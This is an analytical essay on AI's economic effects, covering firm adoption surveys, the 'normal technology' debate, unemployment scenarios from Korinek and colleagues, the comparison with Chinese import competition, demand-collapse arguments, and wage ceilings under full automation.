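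The survey could not record very large expectations because its highest answer was any gain above 5%, which Yotzov and colleagues counted as 7.5%. An executive who expected productivity to double therefore raised the average no more than one who expected 8%. But only 12% chose that answer, and 60% expected no effect. Most of these executives were not planning for an abrupt change in any of its three senses. However, they answered before the AI models of 2026 appeared, and their earlier forecasts were accurate in years without a comparable technology.

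Newer surveys show that AI use is rising. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) charted US Census Bureau data showing that the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. Estimates differ mainly because surveys ask different people different questions, as Benaich (2026), an AI investor, explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organisations that regularly used AI, but over a third of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp instead counts businesses that paid for an AI product in a given month.

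Few of the surveys measure how deeply firms use AI. The Goldman Sachs figures below come from The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The figures from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, come from Market Business News' *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI*.

| Firms covered | Share using AI | Share of users with AI built into core operations |
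|---|---|---|
| Four-country executive survey, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | – |
| US firms with 250 or more employees, October 2026 | 41% | – |
| US firms with fewer than 50 employees, October 2026 | 21–24% | – |
| US businesses in Ramp's payment data, September 2026 | 56% | – |
| Small US firms from a Goldman Sachs programme, August 2026 | 86% | 18% |
| Investor-backed firms in emerging markets, IFC survey | 71% | 10% |

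The last two groups are not typical firms, since one consists of graduates of a business course and the other has venture-capital or private-equity money. If even they have rarely built AI into their core operations, ordinary firms have probably done so even less often.

Some executives report much larger gains. In Morgan Stanley's surveys of ten industry groups, companies put their average productivity gain from AI over the previous year at between 8.2% and 12.3%. If such gains were typical, American productivity would be growing several times faster than usual. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effect on national productivity still appeared small, and that the recent pickup had mostly begun before generative AI spread. Baslandze and colleagues found a similar gap and think that revenue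 takes time to catch up. Monsanto reports in *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that about 95% of what executives said about AI and productivity on those calls concerned future gains.

### The "normal technology" argument

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread as earlier technologies did. They expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution. They describe a process in which better AI methods lead to products, some people adopt the products early, and organisations then adapt their structure. Narayanan says the last stage takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering, where AI coding agents spread early.

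He concludes that AI companies cannot reach any milestone in the laboratory that would suddenly put everyone out of work. *AGI is not a milestone*, an earlier essay from AI as Normal Technology, makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. If a company announced AGI, its customers would have the same contracts, staff and procedures the next morning, whereas the first atomic bomb was impossible to miss and had immediate effects.

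Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but still thinks that no laboratory milestone would end most jobs at once.

Organisations may adapt to AI faster than they did to earlier technologies. An electric motor could not design the factory around it, whereas AI can write the software, plan the new workflow and train the staff. Other changes are slower because managers must agree to give up departments, customers must trust the result, and legislatures must change laws. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that better models may remove fewer of these barriers than people often assume.

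Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind's founder, thinks that AI is advancing extremely fast but that companies will need time to restructure around it. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, he recalls how long ago people predicted that driverless taxis would soon be everywhere.

Narayanan's argument is convincing against an overnight change, but much less so against a change within five or ten years. If AI made organisations adapt four times as fast as they adapted to electricity, the process would take ten years, which could still be abrupt for workers in the middle of their careers.

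### Why a delay could end in a jump

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, offer a different reason why the economy has changed so little. They distinguish competence (skill at individual tasks such as coding) from coordination (how well agents work together). AI's competence has improved greatly, but companies compete as organisations, so the visible transformation may not come until coordination improves too. Imas, who also co-wrote the case for growth of 4–5%, now leads research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded.

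Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports a test of 100 people in six fields, from mathematics to economics. Performance in one field was a poor predictor of performance in the others, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Copies of one AI model may all fail on the same tasks, so a second copy often adds labour but not a different view. A human team can therefore beat an AI that outperforms each member on average.

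The essay describes four cases:

- With "minimal AGI", AI matches the average person at every task. Human teams still win and firms stay about the same size, but pay falls for the skills that AI has matched.
- With "supercompetent" AI, machines beat every expert at everything except coordination. This still does not lead to monopolies.
- With "supercooperative" AI, agents work together far better than people can.
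- With both, which the essay calls artificial superintelligence, AI excels at individual tasks and at teamwork.

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy everything they need on the market. He answered that finding suppliers, negotiating and supervising cost money, and that a firm can sometimes do these things more cheaply. He also argued that firm size is limited because organising a large firm costs money too. Managers run out of attention, and information gets lost each time one person hands work to another.

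A simple example, much cruder than the essay's 108-page model, shows how gradual improvement could produce a jump. Suppose each member of a team loses 1% of working time for every colleague. Total output is then highest with about 50 members, and adding more lowers it. Making everyone twice as competent doubles output but leaves the best size at 50. Cutting the loss from 1% to 0.9% raises the best size only to about 56, but cutting the loss from 0.2% to 0.1% raises it from 250 to 500, and with no loss there is no limit. The same improvement in coordination therefore has a much larger effect when the loss is already small.

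Imas and colleagues say that their theory is not a forecast, but researchers can check one of its predictions. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. Early evidence from Denmark suggests the opposite. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found that firms that adopted AI in 2023 hired fewer people but did not change wages. This may be because wages move slowly in Denmark, where collective agreements cover most workers. The theory also needs better measurements of coordination, because most benchmarks test one model working alone.

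### Firms that start with AI

The delays described so far mostly affect existing firms. A new firm has no departments to close or old software to replace, so it could organise its work around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Outlook Business' *The Billion-Dollar Company of One Is Coming. Is India Inc Ready?* makes this case by comparing Midjourney, an image-generation company with about 40 people and nearly $5 million of revenue per employee, with large Indian IT services firms that earn about $50,000 per employee. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Midjourney sells software that can serve millions of customers, while the Indian firms mainly sell their employees' time.

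Surveys of existing firms would miss the growth of new AI-run firms until it was well under way. If AI-run firms had 0.1% of an industry's sales and their share doubled every year, they would have about 3% after five years and about half after nine. Yotzov and colleagues point out that their survey does not cover firms that have yet to open.

So far, investors have favoured large firms. El Español's *El gigante y el solitario* (2026) describes research by Suraj Srinivasan, Wilbur Chen and Bullipe Chintha on 2,596 American companies. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared, leading companies whose staff did work highly exposed to generative AI earned stock returns 39 percentage points higher than their competitors. Only those that had already built up data skills, research or operating knowledge had this advantage. Share prices reflect what investors expect, not what AI has achieved, and the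 study compares listed companies with one another, so it provides little evidence about start-ups. But the results suggest that AI is more useful to firms with knowledge that a newcomer cannot quickly buy.

New firms face many of the same outside limits, since they also need customers who trust them, licences, and someone a court can hold responsible. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat it as an open question for economists what institutions markets full of AI agents would need. New firms are therefore likely to move fastest in industries such as software, where customers can switch easily and few rules reserve work for people.

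### Slowing AI on purpose

Governments and AI companies could also slow AI deliberately. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

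Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks, so they could keep making their models better at useful work while staying under the limit.

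The economic effect of a limit depends on what is constraining output. If firms are years behind the models they can already buy, a one-year pause in capabilities would reduce output only slightly at first, because firms would still be learning to use existing AI. If Imas and colleagues are right, a limit that kept agents below the coordination threshold could delay the jump for as long as it held. But perplexity measures how well a single model predicts text, so it would be a poor guide to how well many agents work together.

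Competition could undermine any such limit. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, discussed why competition makes restraint on growth unstable. If two countries start with equal output, and one holds its growth to 5% a year while the other grows at 30%, the second is 2.9 times as large after five years and 8.5 times after ten. A government that feared this would have a strong reason to abandon its limit. Restraint is more stable if each side can see that the other is keeping to it, so Kaplan's objection about gaming the measure is also relevant to whether a limit would last.

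Even a successful limit on the most advanced AI might not prevent abrupt economic change. The *AI 2040* scenario proposes a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, the economy in that scenario still grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The newsletter considers these projections absurd, and they are part of a scenario, not evidence. But under a limit on superintelligence, firms could still use any less capable AI, and that may be enough for much of the work in today's economy.

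## Displaced workers: jobs and unemployment when automation is fast

A firm can hand a job to AI in a few months, but the person who did it may need a year or more to find work in a different occupation. If automation is slow, people retire, retrain and change jobs about as fast as the old work disappears. If it is fast, the same number of lost jobs causes much more unemployment.

### Why speed matters

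Let s be the separation rate, the share of workers who leave or lose their jobs each month and become unemployed. Let f be the finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find a job each month. If both stay constant, the unemployment rate settles at about

u = s / (s + f)

For the United States, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a monthly separation rate of 0.92% and a monthly finding rate of 23%. With these rates, the formula gives unemployment of 3.8%, and the average search lasts a little over four months.

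Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of all jobs, and everyone who held one has to find a different kind of work. The number of them unemployed at any time is roughly the number who lose their jobs each month multiplied by the average number of months they spend searching.

| AI eliminates a fifth of jobs over | Workers displaced each month | Extra unemployment, normal search (4.3 months) | Extra unemployment, 12-month search |
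|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.06% | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 years | 0.17% | 0.7 points | 2 points |
| 4 years | 0.42% | 1.8 points | 5 points |
| 2 years | 0.83% | 3.6 points | about 9 points |

The losses would hardly change the national unemployment rate if they were spread over 30 years, even if everyone needed a year to find new work, but they would more than double it if they were spread over four years.

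Fast automation also makes job searches longer. Many people with similar skills apply for the same openings, and the employers who will eventually need these workers may not have created the jobs yet.

Firms can shrink without dismissing anyone if they stop replacing people who leave. Korinek and colleagues assume that 0.63% of workers in office and professional jobs leave for unemployment each month in normal times. A firm that replaced none of them would lose about 7% of its staff in a year. Slow automation therefore mainly affects people looking for their first job. Layoffs start when firms want to cut staff faster than people leave.

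### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory wrote *Economic Scenarios* for the Anthropic Institute. This is in-house research, and Anthropic has an interest in how powerful its AI products seem. But 18 outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft. The equations are also public, and readers can enter their own assumptions in an online version.

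The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) hold 62% of jobs, and AI can directly affect only their work. The second group is everyone else, such as electricians and cooks. AI can speed up a person's work on a cognitive task or do the task alone, and it can also lead to new tasks for people. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so the tasks left to people still limit output.

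They describe three possible paths but don't assign probabilities to them. They estimate that in mid-2026 firms used AI for about 1.4% of all tasks people do.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
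| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
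| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, machines take over about 43% of cognitive work, but cognitive employment falls by only half as much. The economy is larger, so it needs more of the cognitive work that machines still cannot do.

Employers would keep all the remaining cognitive workers if pay fell far enough, but wages adjust slowly. Korinek and colleagues assume that the gap between the actual wage for cognitive work and the wage that would keep everyone employed halves each year. While the gap remains, firms lay people off.

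Those people then look for jobs in both groups. Searching outside their own group is less effective because a software engineer, for example, cannot immediately become an electrician. In normal times, such a search is about 17% as effective as one by a person already in that group. In the extreme scenario, this falls to 4%. By 2030 in that scenario, other occupations have added fewer than 40 jobs for every 100 lost in cognitive work, compared with about 70 in the substantial scenario. The remaining losses become unemployment.

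The national unemployment rate of 11.9% would be higher than the annual peaks after the 2008 financial crisis (just under 10%) and during the Covid-19 recession (about 8%).

Unemployment alone would be a poor measure of the harm. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages could adjust immediately, unemployment would be only 3.1%, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI. If wages instead took about seven years to move halfway to their new level, cognitive workers who kept their jobs would earn 2.8% more, but unemployment would reach 15.2%.

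### How likely the extreme scenario is

The extreme scenario's assumption about how quickly firms adopt AI looks very demanding. In mid-2026, firms used AI in about 10% of the cases where it could do a task. In the scenario, this share reaches 60% in three and a half years, whereas electric motors took about 20 years to spread that far through American factories.

It also requires 56% more capital than the economy would have without AI. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth roughly two years of GDP. Firms would have to build most of it after 2027, and the United States currently invests only about a fifth of its GDP each year.

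Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume capital responds more strongly to higher returns than historical saving would support. They justify this by noting that global capital markets help to pay for AI chips and data centres, which take only a year or two to build. If capital responded a third as strongly, the average wage would fall by more than GDP, relative to their main assumption. In the extreme scenario, GDP would be 21% above its path without AI instead of 32% above, and the average wage would be 9.2% below its path without AI instead of 9.7% above.

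Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide for general readers to the model by Korinek and colleagues, says the extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement and rapid adoption. The model does not include recursive self-improvement. Korinek and colleagues assume how fast AI improves, and in their equations faster research adds almost nothing to output by 2030.

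The model also leaves out robots, business cycles, policy responses and falls in consumer spending. Leaving out robots matters most for the 33.6% rise in other wages, because that rise depends on electricians and nurses being scarce and on machines being unable to do their work.

The model's costs of changing jobs are probably too low as well. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's wage. In the studies that Korinek and colleagues cite, displaced workers who found new jobs took pay cuts of 10–20%, and those who changed occupation lost the most.

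Some reviewers thought the model's extreme scenario worked better as a thought experiment, while others thought its modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, since cheaper work can attract more customers.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. With the typical answers as inputs, the model gave results close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%. Respondents typically expected a worker displaced by AI to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three in normal times. These expectations may influence how people save and vote, but they are weak evidence about what AI will do.

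### The comparison with Chinese imports

Korinek and colleagues say that the American labour market has previously absorbed changes as large as those in the substantial scenario. The way it adjusted to competition from Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s is less comforting.

In 2013, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas in the United States whose industries faced more or less competition from Chinese imports. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to these imports. Acemoglu, Autor and others later estimated the total loss at 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Import growth levelled off around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment and incomes in the hardest-hit areas were still depressed in 2019.

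The 2.4 million jobs lost to Chinese imports over 12 years come to about 17,000 a month. At the separation rate above, around 1.5 million Americans become unemployed in a normal month, so these losses were about 1% of the usual flow. They still damaged some places for a decade, because the people affected did not move to new towns and industries as easily as ordinary job-seekers change employers.

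In a labour force of about 170 million, the substantial scenario would eliminate some 4 million cognitive jobs in three and a half years, or about 95,000 a month. That is more than five times the pace of job losses from Chinese imports. The extreme scenario would eliminate about 22 million, at roughly 30 times the pace of the import losses.

Office workers displaced by AI might adjust more easily than factory workers displaced by Chinese imports did. Factories often dominated a single town, while office jobs are spread across large cities with many kinds of employer, and office workers tend to have more education and savings. But a factory worker could move to an industry that did not compete with China. If AI takes over accounting, legal research and programming at about the same time, an accountant will have fewer similar occupations to move to.

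The gains could in principle cover cognitive workers' losses. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep these workers' income where it would have been without AI, and the rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off. The United States spends roughly that share of GDP on pensions and health care for older people. Korinek and colleagues point out that governments have never made transfers on that scale in response to new technology, and that the areas hurt by Chinese imports mostly received no such compensation.

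### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who used payroll records from ADP on millions of American workers up to June 2026 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They found no widespread job loss across the economy. However, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

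The gap has grown since the November 2025 version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which put it at 16%. In that version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, not by paying them less. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping people do it. The result held when they excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely.

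A gap of 19% measures employment in exposed occupations relative to the others, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of the exposed jobs. The gap would also be 19% if employment fell by 10% in exposed occupations and rose by 11% in the others. It also covers only a small part of the workforce. If people aged 22 to 25 held a tenth of all jobs, and a third of those were highly exposed, the shortfall would be about 0.6% of national employment. This is why the same data can show a large effect on young people and no visible effect on the economy as a whole.

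The study also cannot show on its own that AI caused the gap. It controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as the loss of a large customer. But it measures how exposed each occupation is to AI, so anything else that hit the same occupations at the same time would look like an effect of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists argued the cause was interest rates. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, dates similar effects on young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom to 2022. Central banks began raising rates sharply that year, while ChatGPT was released only at the end of the year.

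Data on output help to distinguish the effects of AI from those of high interest rates. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reported that employment in computer programming fell over the previous two years in France and the United States while the value the industry produced rose. High interest rates would normally reduce both, whereas automation lets an industry produce more with fewer people. The pattern therefore fits AI better, although firms that hired too many programmers during the pandemic could also have cut staff without cutting output.

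Other French evidence leaves the size of the effect open. The French Treasury lists an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers among the trends that could be linked to AI. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France from late February to early April 2026 expected AI to raise their productivity and moderately reduce employment over the following three years. These forecasts do not show whether anyone has already lost a job to AI.

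Company announcements are less reliable. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. The French Treasury warns that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. It adds that nobody can yet determine the total effect on employment, because the technology is recent and firms' use of it is still modest. The European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* describes the total effect as muted, with growing evidence of harm to junior workers in exposed occupations.

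National unemployment will not show for some time which scenario is closest, because nearly all the difference between them appears after 2027. A better early sign would be the gap spreading from young people to experienced workers, which would suggest that employers had begun reducing staff in ways other than hiring fewer beginners.

### Could lost wages shrink the economy?

In the past, people whose work was automated found jobs in growing industries, because consumers spent their higher incomes on other things. Rising incomes account for more than 75% of historical shifts between sectors, according to a 2021 study cited by Alex Imas in a Fortune article (2026). But if AI moves income from workers to a small group of owners, this source of new jobs could disappear, and some people think the economy could shrink.

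Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* illustrates the fear that automation could shrink the economy with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. The owners are rich, but each wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so output collapses. In February 2026 the investment researchers at Citrini Research popularised a similar story with a scenario of a crisis in 2028.

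*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes firms whose layoffs reduce their industry's sales, even though all of them can see this coming. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same job for $30, so a firm saves $70 by automating. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other 70% on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If it has seven equal firms, the one that automated loses only $5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $30.

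Each further job is harder to automate, so a firm acting alone will continue until integrating AI costs $65 a job, while the industry as a whole would profit most by stopping at $35. If integration costs rise steadily, the firms automate nearly twice as many jobs as would maximise their combined profits. If AI cost $80, the industry would lose $15 on every job it automated, but a firm would still gain $15 on each job it automated itself. Promises of restraint would not help, because every firm profits from automating no matter what the others do.

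A universal basic income would raise everyone's spending by a fixed amount, but it would not change what a firm gains from automating one more job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated job, $30 in this example, would stop excess automation.

Their result depends on what owners do with the savings. In the main model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If they spent half of their gains there, that would fully replace the lost sales in the first example ($35 of each $70 saved) and eliminate the excess automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners would spend that much within the industry. But for the economy as a whole, spending in other industries counts too. Their model covers one industry, so it is a better argument that particular industries could automate too much than that total spending would collapse.

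In Imas's model of the whole economy, output can fall when income shifts from workers to owners, because owners spend less of each extra dollar. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60% of income, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar on average. If consumption that does not depend on current income is 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. If the labour share falls to 5%, average spending drops to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Even if lower prices raise the fixed part of consumption to 40, output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

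On the same assumptions, the labour share of 45% in the extreme scenario would also cause a fall, of about 17%. But this version of the model has no investment, so any income that owners don't spend disappears.

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects to this step in the Citrini scenario. When income moves from workers to owners, the owners spend some and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment. Technology companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Imas and Philip Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, made the same argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They argued that output would shrink only if owners reached a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and also refused to invest, which they consider very unlikely when AI is creating so many things worth building.

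Imas calculates that if the labour share fell to 5%, investment would have to exceed half of output to fill the gap in spending, compared with 15% before. If investment could not rise that far, output would fall to about 37. But the extra capital in the extreme scenario would require investment on roughly that scale, so if AI were that productive, the economy would be short of savings rather than spending. A collapse is more plausible if AI can replace workers but does not create many profitable new investments.

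A lasting slump would require interest rates to stop falling before they had encouraged enough investment, as happened in many countries after 2008. American interest rates were high enough in late 2026 that the Federal Reserve had plenty of room to cut them. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) conclude in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* that automation can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, and that lower interest rates can turn the slump into a boom. They warn that AI also makes it harder for a central bank to keep both inflation and unemployment low in the short run.

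Imas and Trammell's reply is convincing about total spending, but it does not solve the problem of jobs. An owner who builds a data centre instead of paying an accountant spends as much as before, and the accountant is still unemployed. Imas expects weaker spending by workers to slow growth without reversing it, and stresses that people could suffer badly even if output kept rising.

Governments may respond better to a sudden rise in unemployment than to a slow one. In the interview, Imas suggested that a rapid rise of two or three percentage points would become a national emergency and bring quick government help, as the pandemic did. He was more worried about gradual job losses, in which people find other work at lower pay. American telephone operators lost their jobs this way between about 1920 and 1940. Companies installed automatic exchanges gradually, so no single year looked like a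 crisis, but many operators ended up in worse-paid work.

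## Wages and income if machines can do every job

The telephone operators found other work because machines could not yet do it. If machines could do every task, cognitive and physical, and firms had time to adopt them, people could still have jobs, but the cost of machines would limit their wages.

### The wage ceiling

If a machine can do an hour's work at a cost of c, no employer will pay a person more than c for the same work. The cost includes chips, electricity, repairs and any human supervision.

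In a hypothetical example, an AI bookkeeping system costs $12 an hour to run and does as much work per hour as a typical bookkeeper. A typical bookkeeper who used to earn $30 an hour can now earn at most $12. One who works twice as fast can earn up to $24, because an employer would need two hours of machine time to replace her. If better chips then cut the running cost to $1.20 an hour, these wage ceilings fall to $1.20 and $2.40. A minimum wage above the ceiling would not raise anyone's pay, because employers would use the AI system instead.

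Lower pay doesn't always make the bookkeeper poorer, since machines also make the things she buys. If machines produced everything and all machine work became ten times cheaper, prices would fall tenfold, and $1.20 would buy what $12 had bought before. But if half of her budget went on rent and rents stayed the same, goods and housing that used to cost $12 would cost $6.60, and an hour's pay would cover only 18% of that. She becomes poorer if the cost of doing her job by machine falls faster than the prices of the things she buys.

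Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, worked out what the ceiling means for a whole economy. In the simplest case of the model that Restrepo (2025) sets out in *We Won’t be Missed*, output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing capacity, H is the computing it would take to reproduce all the work that people do, and A is the output from each unit of computing. Before full automation, people and computers need each other, so more computers make each worker more valuable. Afterwards their contributions simply add up. Doubling Q raises output but adds nothing to what an hour of human work is worth, so wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow. Restrepo expects average wages to settle above their level before full automation, so this is not a prediction of general poverty. But labour's share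 of income can be no more than H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as computing expands.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers can do about 10²¹. On these estimates, eight billion human brains have thousands to millions of times the capacity of the world's computers. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, it would match that of human brains in about 10 to 17 years, and labour's share of income could then be at most half. Three years later it could be at most 6%. The estimates of brain power are very rough, but a thousandfold error in them would change the date by only about eight years. Chip production may not keep growing that fast, which would delay the date.

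### Comparative advantage

One common reply to worries about wages is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century. A country can gain from trade with another that is better at producing everything, because the more productive country does best to concentrate on the work where its advantage is greatest. Similarly, AI could be better than people at every job and still leave them plenty to do, as long as there are too few chips or robots to do all the work.

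Suppose an hour of chip time earns $100 in drug research, and the same chip could draft a routine contract in six minutes. Drafting the contract would use chip time worth $10 in research, even if the electricity cost only a few cents. A person who takes an hour to draft it can therefore earn up to $10 for that hour. If the supply of chips grows until an hour of chip time is worth only $10, the most that person can earn falls to $1. Comparative advantage keeps the person employed in both cases, but the value of machine time limits the wage.

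Computing seems to be scarce at the moment. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, notes that renting an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out. Better AI models had made each hour of chip time more valuable. While this continues, it raises the wage ceiling.

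Restrepo explains why people could not keep the most important work to themselves. He calls a task a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, like producing energy or delivering goods. Suppose AI produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. Energy production would keep growing while deliveries did not, until moving some machines into deliveries paid better than producing more energy. Ricardo's principle allows this. In Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but a large enough country can produce both goods and set their relative price.

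People might keep some work that growth does not depend on, which Restrepo calls supplementary. He suggests it could include crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics. Nobody automates this work because the computing would cost more than people charge, so wages there are also below the ceiling.

Some employers might not hire people even at a wage below the ceiling. Patel and his guests discussed work processes designed for AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people. Adding a person to such a process could slow it down or lower the quality of its output, which might cost the employer more than it saves by hiring a person.

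### Why wages could rise first

Automation can raise wages for a long time before it lowers them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled this with tasks that differ in complexity, where machines take over ever more complex ones. Suppose each machine does as much work in an hour as a person, machines can do a share m of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. With K machines and L workers, output in their model is

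Y = 1 / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

as long as there are more machines for each automated task than people for each remaining one. The table gives the results for one worker with 9 machines and for one with 18. A wage of 1 is what a worker would earn with no machines at all.

| Tasks machines can do | Output, 9 machines | Wage, 9 machines | Labour share, 9 machines | Wage, 18 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
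| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% | 6.5 |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% | 7 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 |

At first, machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable because the economy needs more of those tasks. As machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the few that are left, and their wages fall. With 9 machines per worker, people stop being scarce once machines can do 90% of tasks, and from then on an extra worker is worth exactly as much as an extra machine.

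Having more machines delays the fall in wages. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which makes labour less scarce, and investment, which gives each remaining worker more machines to work with. The earlier weak-link calculations assumed unlimited machines, so wages in them rose until machines took over the last task. But once machines do every task, the wage is 1 no matter how many machines there are.

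Wages could change abruptly even when output does not. For example, with 9 machines, raising automation from 80% to 90% increases output by only 11% but cuts the wage by more than two thirds.

In simulations by Korinek and Suh, output and wages both keep rising at roughly the rate of the past century if there are always complex tasks that machines can't do and automation keeps its historical pace. If machines master every task within 20 years, or within 5, growth is much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large block of work, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then recover once investment has caught up, so a fall in wages isn't necessarily permanent.

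*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) contains the related result that the labour share at which average wages are highest depends only on capital per worker. If the labour share is above that level, further automation lowers the share and raises the average wage. By the paper's estimates, today's economies are above it. In the table, too, the wage rises from 3.2 to 4.3 while the labour share falls from 90% to 62%. A falling labour share is therefore not a reliable sign that average wages will fall, although some workers can lose even while the average rises.

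### Services people want from a person

The ceiling on wages does not apply if customers want a person to do the work, because the person is then part of what they are paying for and no machine offers the same service. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this the relational sector, which includes teaching, therapy, childcare and live performance. People spend more on these services as they get richer, so if machines make goods cheap, people could spend a larger share of their income on one another's services.

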